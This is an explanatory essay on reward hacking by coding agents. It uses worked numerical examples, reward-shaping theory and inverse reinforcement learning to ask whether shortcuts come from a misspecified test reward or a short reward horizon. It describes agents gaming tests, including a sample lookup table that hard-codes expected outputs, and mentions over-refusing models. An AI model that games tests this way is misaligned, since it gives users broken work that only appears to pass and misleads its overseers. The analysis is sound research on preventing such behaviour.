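# Short horizon or misspecified reward: how to tell why a coding agent takes shortcuts

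## Coding agents, tests and the two explanations

A coding agent is a software system that uses a large language model to do programming work. The model only produces text, so ordinary software called a harness lets it open files, edit them, run programs and read the results before it chooses its next action. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists repository navigation, code editing, program execution and repair in response to feedback as typical parts of a harness. A user describes a job and the agent returns a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, Codex writes features, fixes bugs, answers questions about a codebase and proposes changes for human review.

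Coding agents sometimes take shortcuts, writing code that passes the tests without doing the job, or code that does the job now but makes later changes harder. This could be because the scoring accepts bad work, or because it ends before the problems with the work appear. The two explanations call for different fixes, and telling them apart requires knowing how developers train these agents.

### How tests become a reward

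Many developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind Codex at its launch, this way on real coding tasks.

The tasks often come from the history of open-source projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a pull request (a change that the project's maintainers have accepted) and the issue (the bug report or feature request) that prompted it. The pipeline separates the repair from its tests and restores the project to its state before the change. The tests must fail on that old state and pass once the repair is applied. The agent in training receives the issue and the old state, and has to write its own repair.

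In the coding experiments of *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, the training software scores each patch in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment). It resets the project to the prescribed version, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files, undoing any edits the agent made to them, and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the behaviour that the issue asks for and fail until it is implemented. Pass-to-pass tests already pass before the patch and check that existing behaviour still works. The reward is 1 if all tests of both kinds pass and 0 otherwise.

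Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe and write it as a product in which each test contributes a 1 or a 0, so one failure makes the whole reward 0. If the reward were instead the fraction of tests that pass, an agent could get most of it by changing nothing, because most tests in a typical task are pass-to-pass.

In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the agent attempts the same issue several times, and each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. If one of four attempts passes, it gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the three failures gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Training then makes the choices in the passing attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, this calculation doesn't depend on how the successful patch passed.

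Agents also run tests while they work. An agent can read or run the visible tests during the attempt, but it never sees the hidden tests, which decide the reward in the standard recipe.

### What the tests leave out

A test suite checks only a few of the things a user expects from a program. The Qwen Team calls tests and other verifiers "proxies for intent, never the intent itself". *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, notes that software has to meet competing criteria such as correctness, efficiency, security and readability, and that most rewards cover only some of them.

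Tests can fail a correct solution, for instance when they require a typo that the original programmer left in the output. They can also pass an incorrect solution, which is the error that matters for shortcuts. A reward is misspecified if it can be high when the work is not what its designer wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, traces reward hacking to a mismatch between the designer's intentions and the reward function the designer wrote.

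Hard-coding is the plainest shortcut in programming, where the code returns the answers the tests expect instead of computing them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, describes it in the instructions for its automated reviewer as returning specific outputs for known test inputs without solving the general problem.

A sound check, unlike a leaky test suite, passes code only if it behaves as requested now, on all relevant inputs. In general this is an ideal, and the Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem (1953), by which no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. For a small job an evaluator can come close, for example by trying every date in a century (36,525 inputs).

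### Episodes, discounting and the reward horizon

An episode is one stretch of work after which the agent is scored and nothing later affects its reward. In the training described above, one attempt at one issue is one episode. Within an episode, or across several tasks if the designer joins them, reinforcement learning aims for the largest discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ·r_T

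Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and T the last step whose reward counts. The discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. At γ = 1 all rewards weigh the same. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Farquhar and colleagues call this case myopic optimisation and equate it with a horizon of one step.

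The reward horizon, set by T and γ, is how far into the future an action's consequences still count in its reward. In test-scored training, the only reward usually arrives when the tests run, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy of the project. Later effects of the patch are not included in the sum, so the reward stays at 1 even if a colleague later spends an afternoon dealing with problems the patch caused.

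To study whether shortcuts make later work harder, it is convenient to treat a whole task as one step. Then r₀ is the score for the current task, and r₁ is the score for a follow-up task, which builds on the code left by the first.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Papers use "horizon" for quite different quantities, sometimes in the same paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, write of systems "trained with longer horizons" and of "longer task horizons".

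In work on coding agents, "horizon" mostly refers to the length of a task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need, so a simple task doesn't count as long just because an agent takes fifty actions on it. Others count human working time. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in the hours a person would need, that it completes at a fixed success rate such as 50 per cent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, uses the word in a similar way. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write of long-horizon coding agents in *Before the Rollout Ends*, they mean agents that take a long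 and expensive series of actions before receiving any reward, though the reward still stops when the task ends.

The reward horizon, by contrast, is chosen by whoever designs the training. A two-minute edit can have a long reward horizon if its score includes what happens in the next ten tasks, while a two-day project scored only by tests at the end of the second day has a short one.

A third quantity is the agent's planning horizon, which is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. This can be shorter or longer than the reward horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues) shows that an agent with an imperfect model of its environment can do better by planning over a shorter span than the one on which it is judged. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained only on immediate reward can still act sensibly over long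 stretches, much as language models that learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time write coherent paragraphs. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tries to measure planning directly, by predicting a model's next tokens from its internal state in the middle of a chain of reasoning, and finds only limited foresight.

A short reward horizon only removes an incentive to write tidy code. An agent may still write tidy code without ever being rewarded for doing so, perhaps because it learned from tidy code.

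### An example: reading dates from invoices

Suppose a firm receives invoices, each with one date in the form day/month/year. Its program needs two functions that use this date, one to enter the invoice in the books and one to work out the payment deadline thirty days later. A user asks an agent to write both. The agent can read ten tests, each with a sample invoice and the two expected results, and the same tests decide its reward.

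The agent can write a lookup table of the ten answers:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

ANSWERS = {
    "Invoice 1041, 03/04/2026": date(2026, 4, 3),
    "Invoice 1042, 17/11/2025": date(2025, 11, 17),
    # ... eight more entries, one per example test
}

def booking_date(invoice):
    return ANSWERS[invoice]

def due_date(invoice):
    return ANSWERS[invoice] + timedelta(days=30)
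```

This is hard-coding. All ten tests pass, and the eleventh invoice crashes the program.

It can also write a correct parser, the piece of code that finds the date in the text, and paste it into both functions:

```python
import re
from datetime import date, timedelta

def booking_date(invoice):
    d, m, y = map(int, re.search(r"(\d\d)/(\d\d)/(\d{4})", invoice).groups())
    return date(y, m, d)

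def due_date(invoice):
    d, m, y = map(int, re.search(r"(\d\d)/(\d\d)/(\d{4})", invoice).groups())
    return date(y, m, d) + timedelta(days=30)
```

Or it can write the parser once and let both functions use it:

```python
import re
from datetime import date, timedelta

def read_date(invoice):
    d, m, y = map(int, re.search(r"(\d\d)/(\d\d)/(\d{4})", invoice).groups())
    return date(y, m, d)

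def booking_date(invoice):
    return read_date(invoice)

def due_date(invoice):
    return read_date(invoice) + timedelta(days=30)
```

The pasted parser and the shared parser give the same result for every invoice, so no test of today's behaviour can tell them apart. They differ in maintainability, which is how easily code can be changed or extended. Suppose the follow-up task is to accept a new supplier's dates, which look like 2026-04-03. The next programmer edits one function if the parser is shared, but has to find both copies if it was pasted. If they miss one, the firm books the new invoices properly but has no payment deadline for them. This problem comes from today's code but appears only when someone later changes or extends it. It is small with two copies in ten lines, and grows with the number of copies and the size of the project.

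Researchers have built tasks around this kind of choice. In one by Zhu and colleagues, the project already contains code that parses and validates filters, and the agent is asked to add a new way to type them, such as "status=open, priority=3". The agent can translate the new form and pass it to the existing code, or write a second parser. In another task, the agent has to extend an addition function to one number type after another. Of 23 tested configurations, 17 pasted a new copy of the function for each type, and every unit test passed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where two versions of the same code both pass their current tests, but a later change succeeds on one and fails on the other.

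The three horizons are also distinct in the invoice job. The task length is a few minutes of work, and the reward horizon ends with the ten tests. The planning horizon depends on whether the agent, while writing the booking function, considers that the deadline function will need the same code.

### Two explanations and two questions

Under the misspecified-reward explanation, an agent takes a shortcut because it can pass the check without doing the work. The lookup table is a clear example, because the code is already wrong when the agent delivers it and ten tests are too few to reveal that. Under the short-horizon explanation, the check may judge the code's current behaviour well, and the agent takes the shortcut because the problems it causes appear after the episode ends. The pasted parser is an example of this.

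The two explanations overlap, because a reward that ignores how code holds up next month is also misspecified in a broad sense, since the designer presumably wanted code that lasts. In practice, they differ in the fix. A misspecified reward needs a better check on the same day, while a short horizon needs a score that also counts later days. When someone notices a fault does not show which explanation applies. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports a change that repaired only the places the tests covered, passed the tests of two successive tasks and then broke code that came later. The damage surfaced late, yet broader tests on the first day might have caught it.

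Two questions separate the causes, and each changes one thing while the other stays fixed.

- Which shortcuts survive a perfect immediate check? The episode stays as short as before, and a sound check replaces the ten tests. The lookup table now fails, and the pasted parser still passes.
- Which shortcuts survive a longer horizon with the same check? The ten tests stay as they are, and the score on the follow-up task now counts as well. The pasted parser becomes a liability, while the lookup table may live on if the follow-up also comes with a few visible examples that the agent can copy into the table.

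## Four combinations of check and horizon, worked with numbers

Whether an agent still takes a shortcut under a sound check or a longer horizon depends on the reward it earns in each case. The payoffs below for the invoice example are invented. The agent chooses between the lookup table, the pasted parser and the shared parser, and its reward is the score from the check minus the effort of writing the code.

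Effort includes the reading an agent does before it writes. In a ten-line program, a shared parser takes no more work than a pasted one. In a large project, the agent has to find the existing parser and check that other code using it still works, so the shared parser gets the highest effort. Trainers do sometimes subtract a penalty for effort from the reward. Farquhar and colleagues subtracted 0.01 for every step in a small grid game, so that the agent would finish quickly, and a small amount for long code in a programming task.

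The follow-up task is to accept the new supplier's dates.

| | Lookup table | Pasted parser | Shared parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on today's task | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score on the ten visible tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score on a sound check | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up, honest work (effort 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Follow-up, gaming a weak check (effort 0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A weak check, like the ten visible tests, is one the agent can satisfy without doing the job. The sound check gives the lookup table half credit because the table handles the ten sample invoices. An all-or-nothing check would give the table 0, making hard-coding look even worse, and leave the two parsers' scores unchanged.

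### When only today's task counts

With the ten visible tests and one task per episode, the agent earns 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 with the lookup table, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 with the pasted parser and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 with the shared parser. All three pass, so the agent earns the most with the smallest deduction, which means hard-coding the answers in the lookup table.

With a sound check, the lookup table earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while the parsers still earn 0.8 and 0.6. Hard-coding drops from best to worst, although the reward horizon is as short as before. The pasted parser now earns the most, because it does everything the user asked for today and has 0.2 less deducted than the shared one.

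Conversely, shortening the horizon does nothing against hard-coding. Farquhar and colleagues call hard-coding a single-step reward hack, meaning one undesired action that gets a high reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps to work together. Their training method rewards each step separately to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, but they note that an agent in their programming task could still hard-code the expected outputs.

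If the reward ignored effort, all three versions would tie on the visible tests, and the two parsers would tie on a sound check. The reward would then neither encourage nor discourage the shortcut, and the agent's choice would depend on its existing habits.

### When the follow-up counts too

Now suppose the episode includes the follow-up task, at first with a discount factor of 1. If weak checks score both tasks, the agent can game the follow-up from any starting point by copying its visible examples into the code. That earns 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, whereas honest work loses 0.2 and so earns at most 0.8. The totals are 1.8 for the lookup table, 1.7 for the pasted parser and 1.5 for the shared one. The longer horizon adds 0.9 to each, so the ranking doesn't change. The pasted parser's duplicated code doesn't reduce the follow-up reward, because duplication only causes trouble for someone who has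 to extend the code properly.

With sound checks on both tasks, the agent has to do the follow-up honestly, and its starting point matters. After subtracting the effort of 0.2, the follow-up is worth −0.1 from the lookup table, 0.2 from the pasted parser and 0.7 from the shared parser. The totals are:

- lookup table: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3
- pasted parser: 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0
- shared parser: 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3

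The shared parser now earns the most reward if the follow-up has enough weight. With a discount factor γ, the shared parser earns 0.6 + 0.7γ and the pasted parser earns 0.8 + 0.2γ, so the shared one is ahead only if γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.3, pasting still earns more (0.86 against 0.81), even though the episode includes both tasks. More follow-ups lower this threshold. If the shared parser had the same 0.5 advantage on each of two later tasks, it would be ahead above about γ = 0.31, and with an endless series of them, above about 0.29.

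With a sound check today and a weak one on the follow-up, the values are 1.3, 1.7 and 1.5, so pasting again has the highest value. A longer horizon therefore fixes the neglect of maintainability only if the later checks are also sound.

### When a longer horizon also cures hard-coding

Suppose instead that the ten visible tests score today's task and a sound check scores the follow-up. The totals are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the lookup table, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for the pasted parser and 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for the shared parser. Hard-coding gets the lowest total even though the check on today's task is still weak.

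| Check on today's task | Check on the follow-up | Lookup table | Pasted parser | Shared parser | Pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | not counted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Lookup table |
| Sound | not counted | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Pasted parser |
| Weak | Weak | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Lookup table |
| Sound | Sound | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Shared parser |
| Weak | Sound | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Shared parser |
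| Sound | Weak | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Pasted parser |

If a team adds a follow-up task with a sound check and the lookup tables disappear, that doesn't prove the short horizon caused them. The follow-up lengthened the horizon, but it also introduced the first sound check on the code. A sound check on the first task would have removed the lookup tables without any follow-up.

The one-task episode with a sound check is therefore the more informative experiment, since of the two shortcuts only the pasted parser survives it.

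When today's check is weak and a later one is sound, the lookup table has the highest return if the discount factor γ is below one third, the pasted parser if γ is between one third and 0.4, and the shared parser if γ is above 0.4. Lengthening the horizon slightly may therefore only move the agent from hard-coding to copying and pasting.

### Two readings of "perfect check"

A "perfect immediate check" can mean one that measures present behaviour perfectly, as the sound check used so far does, or one that also measures future worth perfectly, so that the score at the end of today's task already reflects how the follow-up will go.

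On this second reading, an evaluator who knew the future could add the follow-up's worth (−0.1, 0.2 and 0.7) to today's reward and end the episode there. With the ten visible tests, the agent would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. These are the same totals as for a weak check now and a sound one later, but the agent receives them in one step, and nothing afterwards affects its reward.

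The pasted parser passes a check that is perfect about the present but fails one that is also perfect about the future. The claim that a shortcut "survives perfect checks" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which kind of check is meant. This also raises doubt about the whole attempt to distinguish a short horizon from a misspecified reward, since a short horizon now looks like a reward that left something out.

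### Are there really two causes?

The same trick works for longer tasks. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trade horizon for immediate reward on a sliding scale. They start with a guess h of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state. A mixing number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the future the agent receives now as a guess and how much it has to wait for:

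new reward = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(next state), with new discount factor λ·γ

At λ = 1 this is the original long-horizon problem. At λ = 0 the agent receives the whole guessed future at once and doesn't look past the current step. In the invoice example with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the agent with the shared parser gets 0.6 plus 0.35 today and the other 0.35 after the follow-up, for the same total of 1.3 as before. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the guess equals the best achievable future reward, the exchange introduces no bias for any λ. They describe the method in *Reward Tweaking* (2020) as having a related aim, which is to find a reward that keeps the original ranking of whole courses of action when the agent discounts more heavily.

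On one view, a short horizon is also a misspecification, because the designer chose where the episode ends. The one-task reward gives the pasted parser 0.8 and the shared parser only 0.6, although the designer wanted code that lasts. This view is also useful in practice because it reminds the designer that they can include the code's future value in today's score without running a follow-up, for example by having someone review the code for duplication.

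On the other view, the distinction matters because the two kinds of missing information become available at different times. Anyone who runs an eleventh invoice today can see the lookup table crash, but how much harm the pasted parser does depends on a change request that hasn't arrived. The equality of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 holds only because the evaluator in the example already knew how the follow-up would go.

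### What reward shaping licenses

The result that seems to support the first view comes from the theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide an agent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. They showed that one can add a reward for moving between states if it equals the difference in some potential function, a number attached to each state. The choice of potential is free. In the usual notation, where Φ is the potential, s the state before a step and s′ the state after it, the extra reward is

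F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

These extras mostly cancel, because the potential the agent gains when it enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. After T steps they add up to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. All attempts start from the same state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for each. If the final term vanishes, the extras change the total for every course of action by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

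In the two-task invoice example with sound checks and γ = 1, let the potential be 0 at the start and end, and let the potential of the code in between be its worth for the follow-up task.

| | Lookup table | Pasted parser | Shared parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential after today's task | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Today's reward with shaping | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Follow-up reward with shaping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
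| Total | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Shaping has moved the whole reward for the follow-up to today without changing the totals. They would stay the same even if the potential were badly wrong. If a reviewer gave the lookup table a potential of 5, the agent would earn 5.4 today and −5.1 on the follow-up, still a total of 0.3.

If an episode already includes the follow-up, a designer can therefore reward tidy code early without changing which code is best. The potential form also guards against an agent collecting reward by repeatedly making a mess and cleaning it up. This would work if the agent got 0.3 for each cleanup and lost nothing for making the mess. With a potential and γ = 1, it loses 0.3 when it makes the mess and gets 0.3 back when it cleans up. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that aren't differences of a potential. They also show that any such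 reward may change the best behaviour unless one knows more about the environment.

The theorem doesn't justify adding the code's future worth to a one-task reward. In an episode that ends after today's task, the final term is the potential of the finished code, which differs between the three versions. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) makes this point for finite episodes in general. The last state depends on what the agent did, so maximising the shaped total isn't the same as maximising the original one. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits to Grześ (2017). With that remedy and a starting potential of 0, the one-task rewards under a sound check go back to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent pastes.

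*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of this remedy. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, all attempts that miss it get the same total, however close they came. The paper's own method leaves the final potentials unchanged. The remedy also makes a maintainability bonus useless, because any reward for tidy code is subtracted when the episode ends.

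Shaping keeps the original objective and looks for rewards that make it easier to learn. A designer who adds future worth to a one-task reward wants to change the objective so that a different choice is best. That may well be the right thing to do, but its merit depends on how good the estimate of future worth is. Farquhar and colleagues use the word more loosely when they call an overseer's approval, which their method rewards in place of observed outcomes, "a kind of reward shaping".

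The theorem also doesn't cover how well an agent learns. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on simulated robots, a standard learning algorithm did worse with a potential-based bonus than with the plain reward. One of their explanations is that the bonus didn't shorten the agent's horizon. In a 2003 account that Bahrpeyma mentions, Laud and DeJong describe shaping as shortening the "reward horizon", by which they mean the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Shaping can shorten that delay without changing how much later consequences count.

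These results only partly support the claim that a short horizon and a misspecified reward are the same cause. Cheng and colleagues show that a long-horizon reward has an equivalent that gives all its reward immediately, but the one-task reward is not equivalent to either of them because it lacks a term that someone has to supply. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best behaviour. The existence of such changes is one reason it's hard to infer a reward from what an agent does.

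### The cost of estimating the future

Adding future value to today's score requires estimating it, and some errors in the estimate are harmless. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every estimate changes nothing, so a reviewer who is equally generous to all code does no damage. In one of their examples, an agent moves left or right along a row of ten positions, and the best plan is always to go right. With the discount factor halved and no estimate of future value, the agent acts short-sightedly. Estimates based on how a random agent fares fix this because they rise in the same direction as the true values, even though the random agent earns less from the starting position than the short-sighted one. Estimates based on the short-sighted agent's own results don't fix it at that setting.

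Errors in the differences between options do matter. If a reviewer of the invoice code puts the follow-up worth of the pasted parser at 0.5 and that of the shared parser at 0.6, the agent earns 1.3 by pasting and 1.2 by sharing. The agent therefore pastes, even though the reviewer ranked the two correctly, because the gap of 0.1 doesn't cover the extra effort of 0.2 that sharing takes. Cheng and colleagues show that if the guess is off by at most ε, apart from a constant, and replaces all future reward, the loss from relying on it is at most ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 the bound is 100ε, which is a worst case.

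Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that people who write or judge rewards tend to mix what they want for its own sake with what they think will lead to it. In a simple example, even a slight mixture of the two makes the agent that maximises the reward do badly by the true standard. Tidy code is a means, valued because it helps later tasks go well. A mild version of the problem appears in the invoice example if the designer adds the follow-up's discounted value to today's reward and also leaves the follow-up in the episode. With sound checks and γ = 0.3, the agent should paste. Counting the discounted follow-up twice gives the shared parser 0.6 + 0.42 = 1.02 and the pasted parser 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92, so the agent spends effort on tidiness that isn't worthwhile at the designer's own discount factor.

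Using a real follow-up task avoids the need to estimate how a given change will go, but someone still has to decide which changes to try. Suppose the next request concerns date formats with probability p and is otherwise unrelated, in which case either parser earns 0.7. The shared parser's expected advantage on the follow-up is then 0.5p, and with γ = 1 this outweighs the extra effort today only if p is above 0.4. An evaluator who scores the code immediately has to guess p. A designer who trains on follow-up tasks sets p by choosing the tasks, and choosing only changes to the date format sets it to 1. The agent will then write shared parsers even for invoices whose format nobody is going to change.

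## Why the finished code does not show which cause produced it

A reviewer who finds the pasted parser in the invoice program can't conclude from it that the agent's reward ended too early, because an agent with a long reward horizon can write exactly the same code.

### Two agents that paste

When the check is sound, an agent rewarded only for today's task gets 0.4 for the lookup table, 0.8 for the pasted parser and 0.6 for the shared parser, so it pastes the parser. A second agent, also under sound checks, has a reward that counts the follow-up task at full weight, but its designer made the penalty for effort three times as large.

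| | Lookup table | Pasted parser | Shared parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on today's task | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effort today, tripled | −0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Score on the follow-up | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Effort on the follow-up, tripled | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This agent also pastes code, although its reward already includes the follow-up. Its reward is misspecified because the designer set the penalty for effort too high for an agent that was supposed to write lasting code. With the original penalty, it would share code instead. Lowering the penalty wouldn't fix the one-task agent, which gets more reward by pasting as long as sharing takes any extra effort. That agent needs a reward that includes the follow-up.

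Many other agents would also paste. Let c be the multiple of the original effort charge and γ the discount factor. Sharing takes 0.2c more effort today and gains 0.5γ on the follow-up, so pasting beats sharing whenever γ is below 0.4c. The reviewer can infer only this inequality from the pasted parser. If c is 1, the limit on γ is 0.4 as before, but if c is above 2.5, every discount factor from 0 to 1 fits. A weak check on the follow-up, or a small chance that the next request concerns dates, would also lead an agent with a long horizon to paste.

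The lookup table is a little more informative because it points to a weak check on today's task, but it also fits either a short or a long horizon.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell (1998) with the observation that this problem has no unique answer, even for someone who knows the best behaviour perfectly. For example, a reward that is the same for every action makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

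Cao and his co-authors study agents that choose with some randomness, which makes the problem more tractable. An entropy-regularised agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The probability that it takes action a in situation s is then proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here Q is the total value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and λ sets the amount of randomness. This agent's choices give more information than those of an agent that always takes the best option, because their frequencies show how much better one option is than another. At λ = 0.2, the one-task agent writes the lookup table 9 per cent of the time, the pasted parser 67 per cent and the shared parser 24 per cent. For the agent with tripled effort charges, the figures are 5, 59 and 36 per cent. With several hundred samples, a reviewer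 considering only these two candidates could tell them apart.

Other candidates can't be separated by any number of samples. Take the observed choice probabilities π and a discount factor, and assign any worth v to each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function f then makes the behaviour optimal and gives the situations those worths:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

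The last term is the discounted average worth of the next situation, s′. In the invoice job, let γ be 1 and the follow-up be worth −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three versions, as before. If today's rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.1, the totals are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the same as for the one-task agent. This agent gives the follow-up full weight, but its reward today penalizes sharing heavily. Because the totals match, it writes the three versions with the same frequencies as the one-task agent, however often the reviewer runs it.

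Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. With 100 situations and three options in each, a reward function consists of 300 numbers. The probabilities of the options in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour gives only 200 independent numbers. The other 100 are the values of the situations, which the observer can set freely. Behaviour depends on Q, the sum of today's reward and the value of the future, but telling a short horizon from a misspecified reward requires knowing the two separately.

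Observing a second agent can distinguish a short horizon from a misspecified reward. Suppose two agents have the same reward but different, known discount factors. The one-task agent's action frequencies give the values 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, up to a constant. The second agent, with γ = 1, gives 0.3, 1.0 and 1.3. The differences, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, are the value of the follow-up. Cao et al. prove that this method works in general, and that it also works with two environments in which the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Either the reward is then determined up to a constant or no single reward fits both agents. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

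The method fails if the agents' actions have too little effect on what comes later. If both parsers were equally easy to extend, comparing the two agents would not show how either values maintainability. When the two cases are almost alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can also cause large errors in the reward.

### Learning the reward and the horizon together

The proof assumes that the observer knows the discount factors, which someone using a company's coding agent usually doesn't. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. Their experts share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In three small simulated domains, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true combination had a reward that reproduced everyone's behaviour. With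 two experts in the simplest domain, every pair of discount factors had such a reward, and about 40 per cent of these rewards carried over poorly to new tasks.

A reviewer with one coding agent has less evidence than either case provides. Three versions of the agent, trained on the same reward with different horizons, would come closer to what the method requires, but only the developer can train them.

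Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn the reward and the horizon together. They find that when there are few demonstrations, a horizon shorter than the expert's true one often reproduces the expert's behaviour better. A short horizon allows fewer different behaviours, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. If an analyst fits a horizon to a few dozen patches and gets a short one, the result may therefore reflect the small sample rather than the agent's true horizon.

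An agent may also discount the future by something other than a constant factor per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes agents that give full weight to the next n steps and none to anything beyond. Such agents can change their plans as time passes. One example uses a different discount rule, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on successive steps. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefit 30. At the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. A coding agent of this kind might set up a shared module in one task, then copy and paste code instead of using the module in the next. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents with these other kinds of discounting, behaviour generally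 doesn't reveal enough about the reward to work out which course of action is best under it.

### How far a language model fits the assumptions

These results concern agents that choose almost optimally, with randomness of a known form, in situations the observer sees repeatedly. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about language models in *IR³*, a method for detecting reward hacking. They assume that the probability of a response from the trained model is proportional to its probability under the base model (the model before this training) multiplied by exp(reward/β). This is the optimum of a common training objective that rewards good responses and penalises drifting away from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

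The formula includes the base model's habits. If the base model pastes code three times as often as it shares it, and the reward treats both the same, the trained model still pastes three times out of four. Someone who infers the reward from the trained model alone would wrongly conclude that the reward favors pasting. Beigi and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the base and trained models' responses.

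The paper's reconstructed rewards correlate at 0.89 or more with the true ones, and models trained on the reconstructed rewards win about half of their comparisons with the original trained models. So the assumption is good enough to be useful in the cases tested, which included models that write overlong answers or refuse too much. None of these cases was a coding task, and each reward applied to a single response, so there was no later task whose value had to be separated out. For an agent trained on two tasks, the same comparison would give only the sum of the current task's reward and the value of the later task. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same behaviour and aims only to find one that explains it. Two earlier attempts to infer language models' rewards, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) and *Learning from Failures* (2025), note the same difficulty.

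Coding agents probably fit the assumptions less well. Training stops after a limited number of attempts, and an agent that never tried the shared parser never received the higher reward it could have learned from. The same situation rarely occurs twice in a large project, so it is hard to estimate how often the agent makes each choice. The observer also has to know how each version of the code will fare later. The ambiguity remains even when someone can watch an ideal agent forever, so more patches from a real agent won't remove it by themselves.

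### Changing the future and holding the present fixed

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer how much weight people give to the future from choices such as when to retire or buy a car. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that choices alone are not enough to determine this weight, called the discount factor, because for any discount factor one can find present preferences that fit the same choices. The paper cites a proof by Manski that every model of a forward-looking person has an equivalent in which the person ignores the future. Likewise, for every coding agent that considers the next task, there is one that considers only the current task and writes the same code.

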